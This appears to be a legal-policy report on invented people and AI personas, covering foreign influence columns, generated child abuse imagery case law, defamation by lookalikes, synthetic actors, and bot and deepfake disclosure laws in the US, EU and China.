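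Election and foreign-agent laws mostly concern who is behind a message. Foreigners may not spend money to influence American elections, and people who do political work in the United States for a foreign government must register and label their material. In February 2018 a grand jury charged 13 Russians and three companies, including the Internet Research Agency, whose staff had posed as Americans on social media. The main charge, conspiracy to obstruct the agencies that enforce such laws, covered invented Americans as well as stolen identities. The identity-theft charges applied only where the identity belonged to a real person. The Russians were never brought to court, and prosecutors later dropped the case against the one company that had sent lawyers.

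The same laws would be hard to use against the people who unknowingly helped Hoskins. The registration law covers agents who act within the United States at a foreign principal's direction or request, and an editor who believes he is publishing an American freelancer is not acting for Iran. The operators themselves were probably abroad.

In practice, the companies whose services an influence operation uses are the most likely to punish it. OpenAI and Meta can close accounts for breaking their terms, without identifying a victim or going to court. This is quick, but nobody receives compensation, and the operators can open new accounts elsewhere.

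### Child abuse imagery and the need for a real victim

American courts have most closely examined whether a ban requires a real victim when ruling on sexual images of children. In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment's protection of free speech does not cover such images, mainly because producing them involves abusing a child. The images are also a lasting record of the abuse, and selling them gives people a reason to make more. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), the Court allowed states to ban possession even at home, again to protect the children in the pictures.

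Congress extended the federal ban in 1996 to computer-generated images that only appeared to show a minor. The Supreme Court struck down that extension in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), because the reasoning in *Ferber* depended on a real child. It considered four arguments for banning the images anyway:

- Abusers might use them to persuade children to take part. The Court replied that government may not ban speech for adults just because someone might misuse it with a child.
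- They might encourage people to commit abuse. The Court found the connection too remote.
- Banning them would help to eliminate the market for images of real abuse. The Court thought the opposite more likely, since producers would have little reason to risk prosecution if artificial images could replace real ones.
- Prosecutors might be unable to prove that a picture showed a real child. The Court replied that government may not suppress lawful speech as a way of suppressing unlawful speech.

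The Court did not rule on altered versions of innocent photographs of real children, but it noted that these "implicate the interests of real children" and so were closer to the images in *Ferber*.

In 2003 Congress passed a new law based on obscenity, a separate category of unprotected speech. To be obscene, a work must appeal to a prurient interest in sex by community standards, show sexual conduct in a patently offensive way and lack serious value. This test doesn't depend on harm to the person shown, so the law could state that the minor need not exist. But because the law is based on obscenity, it is also limited by *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), in which the Supreme Court ruled that government may not punish someone merely for possessing obscene material in their own home.

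The federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit applied both lines of reasoning in the prosecution of Steven Anderegg, a Wisconsin man charged in 2024 over images that the government says he made with the image generator Stable Diffusion. The government conceded that the images depicted no actual child. On 25 August 2026 the court upheld the dismissal of the charge of possessing them at home. The opinion, reproduced in Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), explains that *Stanley* protected private possession and that *Free Speech Coalition* had already rejected each of the government's reasons for making an exception. Anderegg still faces charges of producing and distributing the images and of transferring them to a minor.

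The judges were uneasy about the result. The artificial images before the Supreme Court in 2002 were easier to recognise than today's, and the prediction that investigators would be unable to tell real abuse from generated pictures now looks much stronger. Two of the three judges wrote separately to ask the Supreme Court for guidance, saying that as a lower court they could not change the rule themselves.

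The Eighth Circuit had upheld a conviction under the same law in 2025, in *United States v. Eddie Seaton*, although the images were anime drawings. It reasoned that the First Amendment does not protect obscene images, whether the children in them are real or fictional. The two decisions are compatible because the obscenity count against Seaton was for receiving material, and the Seventh Circuit's ruling covers only keeping it at home. In March 2026, Seaton's lawyers asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. Their *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Hall and Carpenter, 2026) stresses that the drawing involved "no real or real looking person".

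US law can therefore punish someone for an image of a person who doesn't exist, but the justification is different from, and narrower than, the one for a picture of a real child. In mixed cases, prosecutors can rely on either. In June 2026 a jury in Springfield, Missouri, convicted a man of offences that included producing obscene images with AI. According to the Justice Department, he had used a website to depict real female celebrities as minors. The obscenity law did not require prosecutors to prove that the pictures depicted an actual child.

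### Chance resemblance, rented faces and Tilly Norwood

In 1908 the English newspaper the *Sunday Chronicle* published a humorous article about Artemus Jones, a churchwarden from Peckham who was in Dieppe with a woman who was not his wife. The newspaper said it had invented him. A real Artemus Jones, a barrister who was not a churchwarden and did not live in Peckham, sued, and his friends testified that they had thought the article was about him. A jury awarded him £1,750, and the House of Lords upheld the award in 1909 because under English law it did not matter whom the writer had meant.

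In 2001 an English judge refused to apply that rule to a photograph of a lookalike. A woman had sued the *Sunday Mirror* over an advertisement for a pornographic website because the model looked so like her that people who knew her thought she had posed for it. The judge ruled that publishers could not reasonably check every photograph for resemblance to other people, so holding them liable would restrict free expression too much.

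The same argument applies to generated faces, any of which may resemble someone among eight billion people. American defamation law would usually lead to the same result for a different reason, since even a private person must prove at least negligence. Suppose Hoskins's synthetic portrait happened to look like a plumber in Ohio. The plumber would probably have no claim over the first article, but if he wrote to the editor with proof and the newspaper kept using the picture, it could no longer say it didn't know about the resemblance.

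A licensed avatar, by contrast, shows a real actor who has consented to some use of his likeness. In 2024 *The Guardian* interviewed people whose likenesses had appeared in propaganda made by customers of Synthesia, a British avatar company. One was Mark Torres, a creative director in London, whose avatar appeared as a presenter in a video supporting the military ruler of Burkina Faso. Someone in his position is unlikely to win a right-of-publicity claim if the licence covers the use. He might have a contract claim against the company if it had promised to exclude political content, or a defamation claim if viewers recognised him and believed that he supported a coup. A narrower licence would have been his strongest protection, but an actor who needs the money may not be able to insist on one.

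Tilly Norwood is a synthetic actress created by Eline Van der Velden's production company, Particle6. In September 2025, Van der Velden said that talent agents were interested in representing the character, and the American actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, objected at once. The union said Norwood "is not an actor" but a character generated by a program trained on countless performers' work without permission or pay. It also warned that such characters could put real actors out of work.

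Neither objection depends on Norwood depicting a real person. The complaint about training is essentially a copyright and labour dispute, which thousands of performers could share even if no viewer recognised any of them. The complaint about jobs is not normally grounds for a lawsuit, since a producer may replace an actor with a cartoon. The union's remedy is its 2023 agreement with the major studios, which requires a producer to notify the union and give it a chance to bargain before using a synthetic performer in place of a human one. A production company that has not signed the agreement has no such duty.

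Briony Monroe, a Scottish actress, said in November 2025 that she believed Norwood's creators had used her face and mannerisms, and the British union Equity supported her. Particle6 denied this and said it had designed the character from scratch. If Monroe could prove that the company had used her pictures, she might have a data protection claim. If the resemblance was a coincidence, she would be in much the same position as the woman who looked like the model in the *Sunday Mirror*.

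### One column under two names

Suppose the operators behind Hoskins had sent the *Port St. Joe Star* the same column under the name and photograph of Carol Whitfield, a real columnist in Ohio, and had imitated her style well.

| Possible complainant | Column by "Ervin Hoskins" | Column by "Carol Whitfield" |
|---|---|---|
| The named writer | Nobody | Whitfield, for defamation or false light if the false authorship meets either test, and perhaps for use of her likeness |
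| People the column falsely accuses | Defamation | Defamation |
| The newspaper | A claim against the sender for deception or a broken promise about authorship | The same |
| Readers | Usually no claim | Usually no claim |
| Authorities | Foreign-agent or election law, if the facts fit | The same, and possibly identity offences |

Whitfield's claims are weaker than they look. Writing that a war will be expensive is not disgraceful, so a false byline might annoy her without damaging her reputation. Her case would be stronger if she were known for supporting the war and readers now thought her a hypocrite. Many right-of-publicity laws concentrate on advertising and merchandise, and a newspaper column is neither. Copyright covers the words she has written but not her style.

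English law would suit her better, because it gives people a right not to be named as the author of something they didn't write. In 1998 the politician and diarist Alan Clark won a case against the *Evening Standard* for publishing spoof diaries under his name and photograph. The newspaper named the real author, Peter Bradshaw, in the introduction, but the judge found that many readers would miss this. Kate Howell, the food scientist whom the Burke Institute credited with an article on migration, would also have an obvious complaint under that rule. The people who actually wrote the article could complain of copyright infringement if the institute had no permission to republish it.

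The operator would be the obvious defendant in both versions but is the hardest to reach. Whitfield could win a judgment against unnamed people in Iran and collect nothing. A claimant will therefore look for a defendant who is easier to reach.

The newspaper is the closest to being liable, since it chose to print the column. It would owe Hoskins nothing, but it could be liable to anyone the column defamed if it had been careless, or to Whitfield if the false byline was defamatory. If a court treated Whitfield as a public figure, she would have to prove that the newspaper knew the byline was forged or seriously doubted it. The newspaper would probably win if its editor had trusted a familiar organisation.

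A social network or a site like *Daily Kos* has more protection when users post the column themselves. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally prevents people from suing an online service over material that someone else provided. Intellectual property claims are an exception, but courts disagree about whether that exception covers state rights of publicity. Karen Hepp, a television presenter in Philadelphia, sued Facebook after a dating advertisement on the site used a shop's security camera picture of her. A federal appeals court let that claim proceed in 2021. A court in California would probably have dismissed it, because the federal appeals court there limits the exception to federal intellectual property law. NO FAKES would create a federal intellectual property right, which would fall within the exception everywhere.

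The company whose model wrote the column is less directly involved. It did not choose the byline or send the email, and a request to polish an article about military spending gives it little warning of misuse. The case against it is stronger if the tool exists to imitate people, or if the model produces the harmful likeness on request. In January 2026 the writer Ashley St. Clair sued xAI, alleging that its chatbot Grok had generated sexualised deepfakes of her. In claims like hers, the alleged wrong lies in the company's design decisions, as it did in Megan Garcia's claim over an invented companion.

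The FTC briefly took a similar approach to invented people. In 2024 it accused Rytr, an AI writing service, of giving customers the means to deceive by generating detailed reviews that had no basis in what the customer had typed. Rytr accepted an order to stop offering the feature. In December 2025, under new leadership, the FTC set the order aside, partly because it thought the complaint had not shown a violation of the law. Other regulators may disagree, but the case suggests that liability is still uncertain for companies that supply general tools.

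### Who complains when nobody has been copied?

Whitfield would probably hear about the false column from a reader and demand a correction that afternoon, but Hoskins is invented, so he cannot complain about the column attributed to him.

The Federal Communications Commission received comments under both stolen and invented names in 2017, when it asked the public about its plan to repeal net neutrality, a rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments were fake. Companies working for a campaign funded by the broadband industry had submitted 8.5 million of them, many under the names of real people who had not agreed. A 19-year-old college student who supported net neutrality had sent 7.7 million under invented names.

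Many people whose names the companies had used searched the comments, found themselves and complained. The student had invented the commenters, so none of them could complain. The companies paid more than $4 million in penalties, while James announced none against the student. The use of real people's names is not the only possible explanation, because the companies had also done it for money.

The law often doesn't need a complaint from the person depicted, which is the best answer to the problem that an invented person can't complain. Anna can report Daniel, Ashley Madison's subscribers could complain about the fake women, and a restaurant can alert the FTC to a rival's invented diners. James investigated false comments filed under invented names as well as those filed under real people's names. Regulators can also bring one case over thousands of losses that are each too small to be worth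 a lawsuit.

That reply works well for commerce but less well for politics. A reader whom Hoskins misled has no money to recover, probably doesn't know she was misled, and would struggle to convince a court that reading one column had injured her. The FTC regulates business practices, not political opinions, and can decline to bring even a strong case. The operators' most determined opponents were investigators at OpenAI, a private company that had no duty to tell the *Star* what it knew.

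Recent legislation may do little to fill this gap. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (Abbas, Chesterman and Putra, 2026) analysed 409 laws, policies and proposals on false or harmful online information around the world. New activity since 2023 has increasingly focused on platforms' systems, the marking of AI content, and rights and remedies for victims. Victims' rights make sense for deepfakes, but when a columnist is invented, there may be no victim who knows enough to use those rights.

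### Free-speech limits on punishing a false identity

A legislature could try to address the problem by making it a crime to pretend to be someone who does not exist. In the United States, such a law would have to be consistent with *United States v. Alvarez* (2012). Xavier Alvarez, an elected member of a California water board, told a public meeting that he had received the Medal of Honor, the country's highest military decoration, though he had never served in the armed forces. He was convicted under a law against lying about military decorations, which the Supreme Court struck down by six votes to three.

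Four of the six justices held that a statement does not lose First Amendment protection just because it is false. They accepted that the government may punish lies told to obtain money or something else of value, such as a job. The other two thought a narrower law might survive, and pointed out that laws against impersonation often require proof that somebody was deceived into acting. Congress then passed a new law that applies only to people who lie about medals to get money, property or another tangible benefit.

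Daniel's lies to Anna are plainly punishable under this reasoning. Hoskins's false biography is closer to Alvarez's boast, although a prosecutor could argue that newspaper publication is a valuable benefit. The Supreme Court also protected anonymous political writing in 1995, when it ruled for Margaret McIntyre, an Ohio woman fined for distributing unsigned leaflets against a school tax. A broad ban on false bylines could apply to a whistleblower who used a pseudonym.

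The difficulty remains even when the operators are foreign. Foreigners abroad generally have no First Amendment rights, but Americans have a right to receive foreign political material. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. A requirement to disclose who is behind an article is easier to defend than a ban on reading it.

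Real candidates have a stronger claim to protection from election deepfakes, but the laws that protect them have also faced legal problems. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls posted a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign advertisement that used a clone of her voice to mock her qualifications. California then passed a law against materially deceptive election content, which allowed parody only with a prominent label. On a video like Kohls's, the required label would have filled the screen. A federal judge blocked most of the law in October 2024 and struck it down in August 2025. He found that it restricted too much political speech when the state could have relied more on candidates and others to respond. He also struck down a related law that required large platforms to remove or label such material, because it conflicted with Section 230.

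Narrower rules can be enforced without judging a political message. Before New Hampshire's 2024 primary, Steve Kramer, a political consultant, arranged calls in Joe Biden's cloned voice that urged Democrats not to vote. The Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million for falsifying the caller ID. A state jury acquitted him in 2025 of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate.

Minnesota's deepfake law has lasted longer in court than California's. Kohls and a state legislator challenged it too, but in 2025 an appeals court refused to block it, without deciding whether it was constitutional. Kohls labelled his videos as parody, so the law probably didn't apply to them, and the legislator had waited too long to ask for an urgent order. The law covers deepfakes made without the depicted person's consent and intended to hurt a candidate or influence an election. A video of an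 invented poll worker describing burning ballots would show no real person who could give or refuse consent.

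## Which invented people must be disclosed by law?

People who watch a video about burning ballots may want to know that the poll worker in it is artificial, even though it depicts no real poll worker who could complain. Disclosure laws require someone to tell them. These laws can apply when no real person is depicted, and they don't prohibit any opinion, so they avoid two of the main difficulties with punishing a false identity.

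Legislators have created two kinds of disclosure duty. The first requires whoever builds or runs a chatbot or an automated account to tell people that they are talking to a machine. The second requires a label on AI-made content that looks or sounds real, and it can apply even if a human does all the talking.

The first duty doesn't cover a man who types every message himself beneath an AI-generated portrait, because he isn't a machine. A swindler who uses a stranger's real holiday pictures has no AI-made picture to label, so the second may not cover him. Neither duty covers someone who invents a journalist without using AI. The operators behind Ervin B. Hoskins did use AI, but they came close to escaping both duties because they sent his columns to editors themselves. Readers of the *Port St. Joe Star* would have learned from a label on the column that software helped to write it, but not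 that its author didn't exist.

### California's bot law

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018), in force since July 2019, is an early law of the first type. It prohibits using an undisclosed bot to communicate with someone in California online, but only if all of the following are true:

- The account is automated, and "all or substantially all" of its actions or posts are not the result of a person.
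- Whoever uses the bot intends to mislead the other person about its artificial identity.
- The purpose is to knowingly deceive that person about the content of the communication.
- The aim is to encourage a purchase or sale, or to influence a vote in an election.

The definition of a bot is harder to apply now than it was in 2018. If a human asks a language model for a comment, reads it and posts it, the post is probably the result of a person. The law doesn't explain how much human involvement is enough. It also defines "person" to include corporations, so a company could argue that it is the person its chatbot's posts are the result of. A court would probably reject this argument, since accepting it would leave the law with almost nothing to cover.

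Hiding that an account is a bot is not enough to break the law. Suppose an automated account poses as a retired nurse in Fresno and accurately lists a candidate's votes on hospital funding. Its operator has misled voters about who is speaking, but could argue that this was legal because the content was true. A prosecutor might reply that the false claim to be a nurse is part of the content.

The last condition excludes much political deception. Hoskins's column on the cost of a war contained no sales pitch or appeal to vote, and the Zurich researchers did not use their Reddit accounts to sell or campaign. The law fits the Chinese dating-app studio better, because the studio used software to play most of the people on its apps, instructed the software to hide this and charged users for more messages. The law would probably apply to any of those conversations with Californians, but probably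 not to the studio's human workers, even when they sent replies that a model had suggested.

The law also covers only public websites and apps. Steve Kramer's phone calls in Joe Biden's cloned voice were meant to affect an election, but the law would not cover a similar call to a Californian.

In 2025 California legislators tried to remove the intent test. *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025) would have required a bot to identify itself when it first communicated with someone and to answer truthfully if asked. Public prosecutors could have sought $1,000 per violation. The bill also widened the definition of a bot to include accounts whose posts were almost all generated by AI, and this might have covered Hoskins's. But the duty to disclose applied only to someone using a bot "to autonomously communicate", and Hoskins's operators chose and sent the material themselves. A committee held the bill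 back in August 2025.

### Later state laws and the federal challenge

Maine's disclosure law covers only commerce, but it does not require proof that a business meant to deceive. The Maine Legislature's *Required disclosure of use of artificial intelligence chatbot* (2025) bars a business from using a chatbot in a way that could lead a reasonable consumer to think it is human, unless the business clearly tells the consumer otherwise. The California Legislature's *SB243*, which covers companion chatbots, uses a similar reasonable-person test.

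The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protection Amendments* (2025) requires a business to disclose its use of AI in a consumer transaction if the customer clearly asks. People in licensed occupations must disclose it at the start of a high-risk interaction, such as one that collects health data or offers mental health advice. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $2,500, but a business is safe from enforcement if its AI discloses that it is AI at the start of the interaction and throughout it.

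A duty to disclose only when asked protects people who already have doubts. A man who believes he is flirting with a woman on a dating app has no reason to ask whether she is software, and might think the question rude. Utah's definition also covers only AI that works with "limited or no human oversight", so a business might avoid the duty by having an employee check each reply.

More such laws are likely. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) lists nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states, although many concern children's safety as well as disclosure.

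President Trump has tried to discourage state regulation of AI. In a December 2025 executive order, he told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state laws that were more than "minimally burdensome", and threatened to withhold some federal grants. According to Ropes & Gray's *Examining the landscape and limitations of the federal push* (2026), he also told officials to identify state laws that compel disclosures in violation of the First Amendment. He asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would replace conflicting state rules.

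The order does not itself repeal any state law. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that the White House had shown no sign of suing a state over its AI law. The White House had also said it would not target laws that prevent fraud or protect consumers, which fairly describes Maine's law.

Congress could override the states more directly. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House proposal from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A rule about what a shop must tell its customers would probably survive, because it concerns the use of a model rather than its development. *Senate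 AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September on a Senate draft that would also override state AI laws. Its effect on bot laws would depend on how broadly Congress defined the laws to be overridden.

### The duties in the EU's AI Act

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act combines both designs. It distinguishes providers, who develop an AI system and offer it under their own name, from deployers, who use one for anything beyond purely personal activity.

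| Provision | Who must act | Duty | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 50(1) | Providers of systems that interact directly with people | Design the system so that people learn they are dealing with AI | Cases where this is obvious; authorised law enforcement |
| Article 50(2) | Providers of systems that generate images, audio, video or text | Mark the output so that software can identify it as AI-made | Help with standard editing; authorised law enforcement |
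| Article 50(4), deepfakes | Deployers | Tell the audience, by a label it can see or hear, that the content is artificial | Authorised law enforcement; a lighter duty for evident art, satire and fiction |
| Article 50(4), text | Deployers who publish AI text to inform the public on matters of public interest | Tell readers that the text is artificial | Text that a human has reviewed and for which someone takes editorial responsibility; authorised law enforcement |

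These duties have applied since 2 August 2026, except that providers with generators already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their output. A company that breaches them can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, the cap is the lower of the two. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach may complain to a national authority, even if they have lost no money, so a reader could report an unlabelled article.

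Disclosure under Article 50(1) depends on who is communicating. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) exclude messages that a human has properly reviewed and sent as the main correspondent. The emails that Hoskins's operators sent to editors would therefore need no notice, even though ChatGPT had written them. The dating-app workers who picked one of three suggested replies are harder to classify. If a worker clicked on the first suggestion every few seconds, a regulator could reasonably conclude that the worker had not reviewed the messages.

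If The Wire by Acutus, the American site with invented reporters, operated in the EU, its automated system, which emailed real people for quotations, would have to identify itself as AI. Under the guidelines, an AI agent should also disclose on whose behalf it is acting. That would be more useful to an interviewee than a notice about AI alone, because it would also show who wanted the quotation.

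The Act makes an exception for AI systems developed and used only for scientific research. The Commission's example is a study of whether people can tell an artificial speaker from a human one. The Act might therefore not require notice in a future experiment like the one on Reddit, although the experiment would still have to meet ethical standards for research.

Article 50(2) applies equally to real and invented people, so an image generator's provider must mark a portrait of Hoskins in the same way as a fake photograph of a president. But readers can't see the mark without detection software, so the Commission does not accept it in place of the label in Article 50(4).

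### Does an EU deepfake have to resemble a real person?

Whether Article 50(4) covers invented people depends on the word "existing" in the definition of a deepfake. Under Article 3(60), a deepfake is a picture, sound recording or video that AI has made or altered. It must resemble "existing persons, objects, places, entities or events", and people must be likely to mistake it for something authentic or truthful.

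The final guidelines that the European Commission approved on 20 July 2026 count a realistic fictitious person as a deepfake, as the draft did. Under paragraph 113, the person shown need not be real, as long as such a person "can plausibly exist or could have plausibly existed". This includes "realistic AI-generated human avatars or personas". A flying sphinx does not count, because it could not exist. The Commission's FAQ page, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, repeats this reading.

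On the narrower reading, "existing" requires the content to resemble a particular real person. Most people would understand the word this way, and on the broad reading it would exclude little besides dragons and elephants that drive cars. If legislators had wanted to cover every lifelike face, they could have written "realistic persons". A company facing a large fine could also argue that it was entitled to rely on the law's ordinary meaning.

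The guidelines themselves don't fit the broad reading well. Under them, a deployer should judge resemblance by making an "objective comparison" between the content and the person it simulates. A deployer can compare a fake video of a politician with the real politician, but has no specific person to compare an invented spokeswoman with.

The best argument for the Commission's position is that Article 50(4) is meant to reduce deception and fraud as well as impersonation. A fake eyewitness can mislead viewers whether or not she looks like a real person. The wording also allows a looser reading, in which a lifelike portrait "resembles existing persons" because it looks like the sort of people who exist. Under that reading, a deployer doesn't have to check whether a generated face happens to match a real person's.

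The broad reading fits the law's purpose better than the narrow one but fits its wording less well. For now the Commission's view matters more in practice, because national authorities are likely to follow it. But the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. Until it does, a company that leaves an invented face unlabelled takes a legal risk, though it would have a respectable defence.

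### Art, private use and edited text

Even the broad reading exempts people who make deepfakes for purely personal, non-professional reasons. The guidelines extend this exemption to private individuals who post deepfakes on social media. A student could post a fake video of a prime minister without having to label it under Article 50(4), while an advertising agency would have to label an invented shopper. Defamation and other laws would still apply to the student. Someone who regularly earns money from such videos counts as a professional. A platform that only carries other people's content has no labelling duty under Article 50, although separate EU rules require very large platforms to manage the risks.

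Artists and satirists must still disclose a deepfake, but may do so in a way that does not spoil the work. This lighter rule applies only if the audience can clearly see that the work is artistic or satirical, and the ordinary rule applies if the work is also informative. A film with a digital copy of a dead actor could qualify for the lighter rule, but a realistic synthetic influencer who simply demonstrates a sponsored product does not.

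The exception for edited text matters most for invented authors. It applies only if a human examines the substance of the article, including its facts, rather than just correcting the grammar, and a person or organisation takes legal responsibility for publishing it.

If a weekly newspaper in Ireland had published Hoskins's column on 22 September 2026, the day it ran in Florida, his operators would have been the deployers because they had used the AI. The column would have needed no label if the editor had checked it and taken responsibility for it. The operators could thus have avoided the duty to label it by deceiving an editor who reviewed it in good faith. However, under the guidelines, editorial control should include checking that sources are trustworthy, and an editor who took the author's identity on trust might not have met that standard.

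The start date would have affected the article's text and portrait differently. Text published after 2 August needs a label even if someone generated it earlier, but a deepfake generated before that date does not. OpenAI had banned the operators' accounts by August, so they probably made the portrait before the rule began.

### Advertising in New York and labelling in China

Under New York law, since June 2026, anyone who produces an advertisement that they know contains a synthetic performer must conspicuously disclose that it does. A synthetic performer is a computer-made figure that seems to be a human performer but is not recognisable as any real performer. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one.

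New York's law covers an invented shopper but not a recognisable copy of a film star, whose rights are described in the previous section. On the narrow reading, the EU definition covers the star but not the shopper. New York's law could cover a stock avatar modelled on a real actor if people can't recognise the actor. It exempts audio advertisements, as well as advertisements for films, games and similar works if they use the performer in the same way as the work does.

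China's labelling measures, in force since September 2025, cover far more. They require visible or audible labels on several kinds of AI output that might confuse the public, including generated faces, synthetic voices and text that imitates human writing. A generated face is covered whether or not it belongs to a real person. Providers must also put hidden information about the content's origin in the file, and users who post AI-made content must declare it.

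Platforms in China must also check files for hidden information that identifies them as AI-made, and tell viewers if they find it. If the information is missing but the platform finds other signs of AI, it must describe the content as suspected AI. Providers may supply a file without a visible label if a user asks them to and accepts responsibility for labelling it, but they must keep a record of the request for at least six months.

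### Four personas under these laws

The table shows when each law would require disclosure of four personas, assuming it has jurisdiction and no other exception applies. The EU columns concern the label in Article 50(4).

| Persona | California's 2019 bot law | EU, Commission's reading | EU, narrow reading | New York's advertising law | China's labelling rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A generated headshot on an account run by a human | No | Yes, unless the use is purely personal | No | No | Yes |
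| An AI-written column under an invented name | No | Yes, unless an editor reviews it and takes responsibility | The same | No | Yes |
| An invented avatar in an advertisement | Only if an automated account uses it to deceive buyers | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| A clone of a politician | Only if an automated account uses it to deceive buyers or voters | Yes, unless the use is purely personal | The same | No | Yes |

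None of the laws in the table requires anyone to disclose that the named author does not exist. The labels required in the first two rows reveal only that software made the headshot and that software wrote or altered the column. Plenty of real people use generated portraits, and software also writes or alters many articles by real journalists, so neither label shows that the author is invented. If the operators had written the column by hand and published it without a photograph, no law in the table would have required a label.

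The advertising avatar is easier to regulate because a business that can be fined is using it to sell a product. If the avatar also talks with customers, Maine's law would require a notice whenever customers might mistake it for a human, and Utah's would require an honest answer if a customer clearly asks whether it is human.

The politician's clone is the only persona that counts as a deepfake under both readings of the EU definition, and the only one that an election law like Minnesota's could cover.

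### Dennett's case against "counterfeit people"

The philosopher Daniel Dennett wanted a much stronger rule. In his May 2023 *Atlantic* essay, *The Problem With Counterfeit People*, he argued that governments should outlaw both making AI-generated people who pass for real and sharing them.

Dennett started from a habit he had studied for decades, the intentional stance. People explain the behaviour of anything that seems to talk sensibly by attributing beliefs and desires to it, and he thought even experts could hardly stop themselves. If so, telling the public to be more careful will not help much. He also thought the most persuasive artificial people would spread furthest, because people would copy whatever held their attention. Citizens would then either believe things that served whoever controlled these systems, or stop trusting anyone they met online. Democracy depends on informed consent,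 so he considered either outcome a threat to it.

Dennett's model was the law on counterfeit money. Governments punish forgery severely because it weakens trust in every other note. Many banknotes carry a pattern of small rings that lets photocopiers detect them and block copying. Dennett wanted AI companies to put a comparable watermark in their products' output, and device makers to install software that would detect it. He also suggested holding companies liable without proof that they had been careless or had meant harm.

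This argument gives a good reason to regulate invented people even when no one can prove a loss. Hoskins's readers lost no money, but his exposure gave them reason to doubt the next unfamiliar freelance writer. A companion that openly identifies itself as AI would not be counterfeit in this sense, just as toy money isn't.

The comparison with money has limits. A central bank can identify forged notes because it issues all the genuine ones, but no authority issues people, and few democracies would want one to certify everybody who speaks online. Dennett's remedy also misses some cases that his reasoning covers, since a person who invents an American columnist without AI damages trust in much the same way but leaves no AI output to watermark.

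### Anonymous speech and the California bill

Many people have good reasons to hide who they are. Margaret McIntyre, the Ohio woman fined over her leaflets, had signed some with her own name and others as "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers". The Supreme Court ruled for her, and the majority held that authors may generally decide whether to include their names, just as they decide what else to include. It cited the country's long tradition of pseudonymous political writing, including the *Federalist Papers*, and the risk that unpopular speakers would face retaliation.

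McIntyre had written the leaflets herself, and her son and a friend had helped her distribute them, so "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers" was a small invented group. A broad law against pretending to be someone else could have applied to her as easily as to a network of sockpuppets.

A duty to disclose automation does not directly conflict with the McIntyre ruling, which concerned a human speaker. An account can be labeled as automated without revealing who runs it. The difficulty lies in enforcing the duty, as civil-liberties groups argued about an early version of the California bill.

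The California Senate Judiciary Committee (2018) described a much broader proposal than the one that passed. It would have covered any undisclosed bot used to mislead Californians, whereas the final version was limited to sales and elections. The earlier proposal would also have let users report suspected bots to large platforms and required the platforms to respond.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that people use bots for satire, poetry and political speech. It also warned that users would report humans they disliked, and that platforms would label or remove some of those people by mistake. Someone wrongly accused of being a bot might have to prove she was human, most easily with identity documents, and could lose her anonymity by doing so.

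Legislators narrowed the bill and removed the platforms' duties. The final law still defines a large platform as one with at least ten million monthly American visitors or users, but it uses the term only in a clause confirming that platforms have no duty under the law.

The objection is strongest against rules that require platforms to find hidden bots. It is weaker against Maine's law, since a shop knows whether it is using a chatbot and can say so without identifying any customer. American courts are also more willing to uphold a requirement to state plain facts in advertising than a requirement on political speech. This helps explain why so many state laws are limited to commerce and would not have covered Hoskins.

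China's stricter enforcement includes requiring providers of these AI services to verify users' real identities. This makes it easier to trace people who remove labels, but also people who criticise the government under false names.

A pseudonymous writer has to disclose less under a content-labelling rule. Suppose an exiled journalist earns her living by writing about her home country under a false name, with a generated portrait to protect her family. On the Commission's reading, she would have to label the portrait but not reveal her name. Some readers might then take her for a bot, and her government could encourage that belief. Hoskins's operators could have put the same label on his portrait, so readers couldn't have used it to tell which of the two writers existed.

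## Does disclosure change how people respond?

An "AI-generated" label could change at least four things: whether people think the content is artificial, how much they trust its source, whether they accept what it claims, and whether they become attached to the persona or spend money on it. Changing one doesn't necessarily change the others. A reader of the *Port St. Joe Star* who saw that label above Ervin Hoskins's column might have believed it and still agreed with the column. *Beyond Credibility*, an article about deepfakes, argues that content can affect people's perceptions even when they don't find it credible.

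The effect a label should have depends on what is being labeled. A fake video confession is worthless as evidence, so viewers who still rely on it after learning that it is fake are making a mistake. But readers who still agree with an argument after learning that software wrote it may have judged it on its merits.

### Warnings about deepfake videos

Many people keep relying on a fake confession even after a clear warning. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) describe three experiments in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*. In two of them, with 175 and 275 Americans, a video showed a fictional local official called John Carter seeming to admit in a bar that he had taken a bribe. Some participants first read a warning that this specific video was a deepfake. A control group saw a version in which slot machine noise covered the incriminating words.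 Participants rated Carter's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to 3 (definitely guilty), with 0 for "impossible to say".

The larger experiment also tested a general warning that deepfakes exist, and an unaltered video of an actor performing the same script. The table gives its average guilt ratings.

| Warning | Deepfake | Unaltered video |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 2.14 | 2.18 |
| General | 0.73 | 1.49 |
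| Specific | 0.62 | 1.29 |

The control group averaged −0.29. Compared with that group, the deepfake raised the rating by 2.43 points without a warning and by 0.91 points with the specific warning, so the specific warning removed a little over 60% of the effect. That percentage is imprecise because each group had only 34 to 48 people.

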